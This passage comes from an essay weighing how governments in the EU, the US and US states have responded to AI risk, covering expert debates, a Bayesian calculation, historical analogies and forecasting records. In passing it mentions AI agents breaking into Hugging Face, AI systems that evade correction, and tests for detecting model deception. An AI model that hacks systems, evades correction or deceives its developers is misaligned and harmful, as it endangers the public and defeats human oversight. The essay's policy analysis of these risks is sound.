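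Europeans also disagree about whether the Act is proportionate. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) is a policy Delphi, a survey in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds. Of the experts, 34% thought the Act's risk-based approach to AI uses was likely to prove itself, 24% thought it unlikely and 43% chose the middle of the scale. One expert said the Act took years to draft, yet many people still found it rushed and premature.

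The dispute over whether the American response has binding force is about whether officials could again use the power claimed in the Fable 5 letter, given the letter's doubtful legal basis. Whether state laws last depends on Congress, where the outlook for the states has improved since the midterms. The main House bill may now leave stricter state laws in place, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments, as Lau and colleagues report.

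### The optimists' case

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the optimists' argument early, in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He objected to "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea in many stories about AI disaster that society does nothing until it is too late. Biden's order, the Bletchley summit and the statement on extinction had all come while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as models improved and more people feared losing control of them.

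Barnett gave three reasons. People often, though not always, plan ahead and listen to experts. Capabilities would grow over years rather than overnight, which would give researchers time to demonstrate failures. And people naturally want to keep AI from killing everyone.

Trump revoked Biden's order, which was Barnett's main example, and for most of 2025 Washington moved in the opposite direction from Barnett's forecast. Barnett was right about Brussels, Sacramento and Albany. He was also right, after a delay, about the White House, since in June 2026 Trump asked for early access to models. His forecast should say that rules tighten unevenly, and that an election can remove a country's rules for a while.

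The break-in at Hugging Face tested an older disagreement that Barnett quotes. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined a series of AI accidents, including a medical AI that hacks a large computing cluster, and thought the public would forget each one as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that people understand oil spills, whereas harm from a new and fast-improving technology would make them fear further harm. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, California sued OpenAI, and the European Commission was still sending the company questions. Schubert was closer to the truth about attention. But no government had adopted a binding rule on how developers contain their agents, so Hobbhahn's deeper point, that the incentives would stay the same, has not been refuted.

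Optimists can also point to the summer of 2026. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, is more hopeful about a federal law than she was a year ago because the public is more engaged and states have passed their own laws. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Support for rules has also spread beyond campaigners. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports and wants the government to be able to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

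Bills and polls don't guarantee legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes opportunities for both parties but argues that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. AP found no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

Barnett himself worried more about bad rules than about missing ones. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which banned people from getting around copy protection even when they infringed no copyright. Some blame it for discouraging research on cryptography. The Fable 5 letter fits his worry because officials sent it without any published standard.

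### The pessimists' case

By late 2026 governments had done only part of what Bengio and colleagues asked for in 2023. Companies that follow the EU's Code now have to explain their release decisions to the AI Office. But no government requires developers to give outside auditors access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development. The EU can take a model off its market but cannot stop a company from training it. Models improved greatly over the same three years, so a government that had done half of what Bengio and colleagues asked could still be further behind than it was in 2023.

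Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a different prediction in 2017, which Barnett's essay quotes. A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky argued that no event would do this for advanced AI, so people would never find it acceptable to act together in time. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had pictured a small team building a powerful AI in a basement, unseen until the end, and that this now looked very unlikely.

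Much of what Yudkowsky thought would remain embarrassing to say about AI became ordinary in 2026, when prime ministers and company heads spoke openly about losing control of it. This counts against his prediction but gives the optimists little support, because governments heard something very like an alarm and mostly responded with reviews, requests and promises.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the argument further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop its development worldwide by treaty. If they are right, almost every row of the table is irrelevant, because published frameworks and faster incident reports would not prevent that outcome. Barnett accepted that the technical problem could be too hard for any normal amount of regulation, but he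 saw no strong evidence that it is. The record of government responses since ChatGPT cannot settle this dispute, which is about the technology itself.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* made the case against the 2025 retreat. The United States dropped its reporting requirement although nobody had shown that models had become safer. A government that relaxed its rules for fear of losing a race could do so again, most likely when the race is closest and developers are most tempted to cut corners. The retreat is therefore a worse sign for future responses than the slow start was.

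### Governments that react but do not prepare

A third reading is that governments respond to harm once they see it but seldom prepare for harm they have only been warned about. The record fits this reading better than either side's. Officials acted within days or weeks of Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, but they had known for years that models were learning to hack and had written no rule about containing them.

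Reacting is enough for some risks. The FBI recorded $10.3 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveys a standing panel of AI experts. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These losses are large, but they come from many crimes over many years, so officials can see which measures work and adjust them. Reacting is also enough for a break-in at a single company, as long as it can restore its systems.

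Governments that wait for a disaster before acting will be too late if the first disaster is also the worst. A pathogen made with a model's help would keep spreading whatever laws they then passed. Developers cannot recall weights they have published, and regulators cannot correct an AI system that has learned to evade correction. An attack on a power grid is an intermediate case, because it could kill many people but would leave governments able to act afterwards.

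Even for moderate risks, governments have to respond before the capability spreads. If California's legislature passes a containment law in 2027 through the normal process, it will take effect in January 2028, almost 18 months after the agents broke into Hugging Face. Downloadable models are only months behind closed ones in hacking skill, so by then several groups that no law can reach may have agents as skilled as those that prompted the law.

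The institute's panel expects governments to do somewhat better than this. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU restricts a model's first release by 2030. Multiplying medians is rough, but the result suggests these experts think governments will probably restrict a release before a disaster forces them to. Some participants did expect warning events to bring protective rules before any global catastrophe, and others did not.

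### How far the evidence should move anyone

A simple calculation shows how much two facts from the record should change the estimated chance that governments will respond adequately to later, harder tests. It starts from 50%. The first fact is that the United States had no lasting binding federal rule on frontier AI four years after ChatGPT. Biden's reporting duty did bind developers for about a year, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls it the only binding federal regulation specifically targeting frontier AI development.

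Suppose this fact had a probability of 0.6 if governments are going to prove adequate, because the danger was still limited and the EU was writing rules anyway. Suppose it had a probability of 0.9 if they are not. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40.

The second fact is that officials acted within days of an alarm in June 2026. If the probability of such a fast response is 0.7 when governments will prove adequate and 0.4 when they will not, the same rule raises the probability that they will prove adequate from 0.40 to 0.54. The two facts nearly cancel out. These numbers are invented, so readers may want to try their own.

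| Assumptions | Start | After no lasting federal rule | After action within days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Same likelihoods, doubtful start | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Same likelihoods, confident start | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Missing rule is damning (0.3 against 0.9), speed means little (0.7 against 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Missing rule means little (0.8 against 0.9), speed is impressive (0.8 against 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

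With the original likelihoods, pessimists and optimists both end up within four points of where they began. The last two rows show that the result depends on how people interpret each fact. For example, speed is weak evidence to someone who thinks officials acted fast because the target was an unpopular company, but strong evidence to someone who thinks they would do the same to any developer.

The easiest mistake is to count linked events as separate evidence. A pessimist could apply the ratio of 0.6 to 0.9 four times, for the missing federal law, the repeal of Biden's order, the attempts to override state laws and the voluntary Accord, and lower the chance of adequacy from 0.50 to 0.16. But all four owe much to the 2024 election. Once we know that Trump won and how he governed, the later events are about as likely under either hypothesis and should barely change the estimate. Optimists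 make the same mistake if they count the June order, the Fable 5 letter and the limited release of GPT-5.6 as three pieces of evidence, since all three followed from the alarm over Mythos. Counting them separately would raise the chance from 0.50 to 0.84, while counting them once raises it to 0.64.

The two facts in the calculation may be linked. Officials had no statute written for dangerous models, which is partly why they used an emergency letter. If so, even governments that will prove inadequate would have been fairly likely to act fast, and 0.4 is too low an estimate of that likelihood. Raising it to 0.55 lowers the final figure from 0.54 to 0.46.

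### Four earlier dangers

People on both sides also argue from history, and four cases come up most often.

| Danger | Early milestone or warning | Main responses | Why it is a weak guide to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | First controlled chain reaction, December 1942 | US Atomic Energy Act, August 1946; separate American safety regulator, January 1975; treaty on reporting accidents, September 1986, five months after Chernobyl | Governments owned the technology from the start, and nobody can copy a reactor |
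| Recombinant DNA (moving genes between organisms) | Scientists call for a pause, July 1974 | Asilomar conference, February 1975; US guidelines, June 1976 | A small number of academics depended heavily on public money, with little commercial pressure |
| Ozone depletion | Molina and Rowland's paper on CFC gases, June 1974 | US ban on most CFC aerosols, 1978; Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | A few companies made the gases, they could develop substitutes, and instruments could measure the damage |
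| Covid-19 | Reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, December 2019 | Lockdowns from January 2020; mass vaccination from December 2020; WHO pandemic agreement, May 2025 | Deaths were visible within weeks, and no company earned money from spreading the virus |

Ozone is the optimists' best case, because governments agreed on binding limits before most people had suffered any harm, though reaching agreement took 13 years. Covid-19 fits the third reading. Governments that had ignored years of warnings about pandemics spent enormous sums within months, then took until 2025 to agree on how to prepare for the next one.

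The history of nuclear power offers evidence for more than one side of the debate over regulation. The United States took less than four years to pass a law on nuclear energy, and another 28 to separate the regulator from the agency that promoted the industry. Sceptics of regulation point to the great harm that rules can do without causing an accident. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, recounts their argument that excessive rules made nuclear energy too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that it could have prevented.

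How fast the response to AI looks depends on the cases chosen for comparison. These four are famous partly because governments eventually took dramatic action. Comparing AI with lead, asbestos and tobacco instead would make the response look fast. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the United States did not finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996.

### Forecasts of regulation

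In January and February 2025, a panel of 24 American specialists thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. The panel was part of a Delphi study reported in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). Its members judged 11 kinds of measure and became more doubtful about the feasibility of most measures over successive rounds.

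The period the panel considered has not ended, but parts of its judgement can already be checked. Romanosky and colleagues advised decision-makers to concentrate on measures that do not need the federal government, and three states have since passed laws. The panel also ranked mandatory audits among the least promising ideas, but Illinois enacted them the following year, and a bipartisan House bill would require them nationally. The experts answered in the weeks around Trump's repeal of Biden's order, which may have made them more pessimistic than they would have been a year earlier or later.

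Whether a forecast of release restrictions proves correct can depend on how the question is worded. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of a restriction on a model's initial release by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days later the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline, but this did not count because the model had already been on sale for three days.

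Crowds on forecasting websites have a good record on AI laws, but mostly on easy questions. In Beck, Aldred and Morrison's *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023), on the site Metaculus, the crowd's final forecast was a 99% chance that the Act would regulate them, and it did. The last estimate in Schoenegger's *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021) was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) ended with a 16% chance of publication before 25 May 2024, which did not happen. The crowd in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* finished with a 1% chance of a federal AI law before 2026, and none was enacted. All four are closing forecasts, made when the timetable was public or the time had nearly run out, so they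 are little evidence of anyone's ability to forecast years ahead.

Longer forecasts disagree. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed a 35% chance that the United States would mandate safety checks on AI models by 20 January 2029. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) showed a 10% chance of a formal veto over frontier releases before 2028. In February 2026, traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, put testing requirements for frontier models by 2028 at 82% and a licence to develop them at 49%, according to a list of questions on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*. Six months of news can hardly explain such a gap. The questions are worded differently and the sites have different users, so no single figure deserves much trust on its own.

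In July 2026, 820 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which is about to close, gave a 21% chance that the U.S. would do so during 2026. Under the criteria, which Manifold's question of the same title reproduces, a measure must impose at least one new safety requirement on a private company. Trump's June order was voluntary, and the export letter was neither a statute nor an executive order, so the year's two main federal actions would not count.

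Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, American regulation would include sensible requirements for uncovering deception by the most powerful models. He had in mind tests such as putting a model in a simulation, altering its weights and questioning it, or asking a second model to judge whether it is lying. Manifold's traders put the probability at 82% on what appears to be the same question. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, but it does not require them to run such tests.
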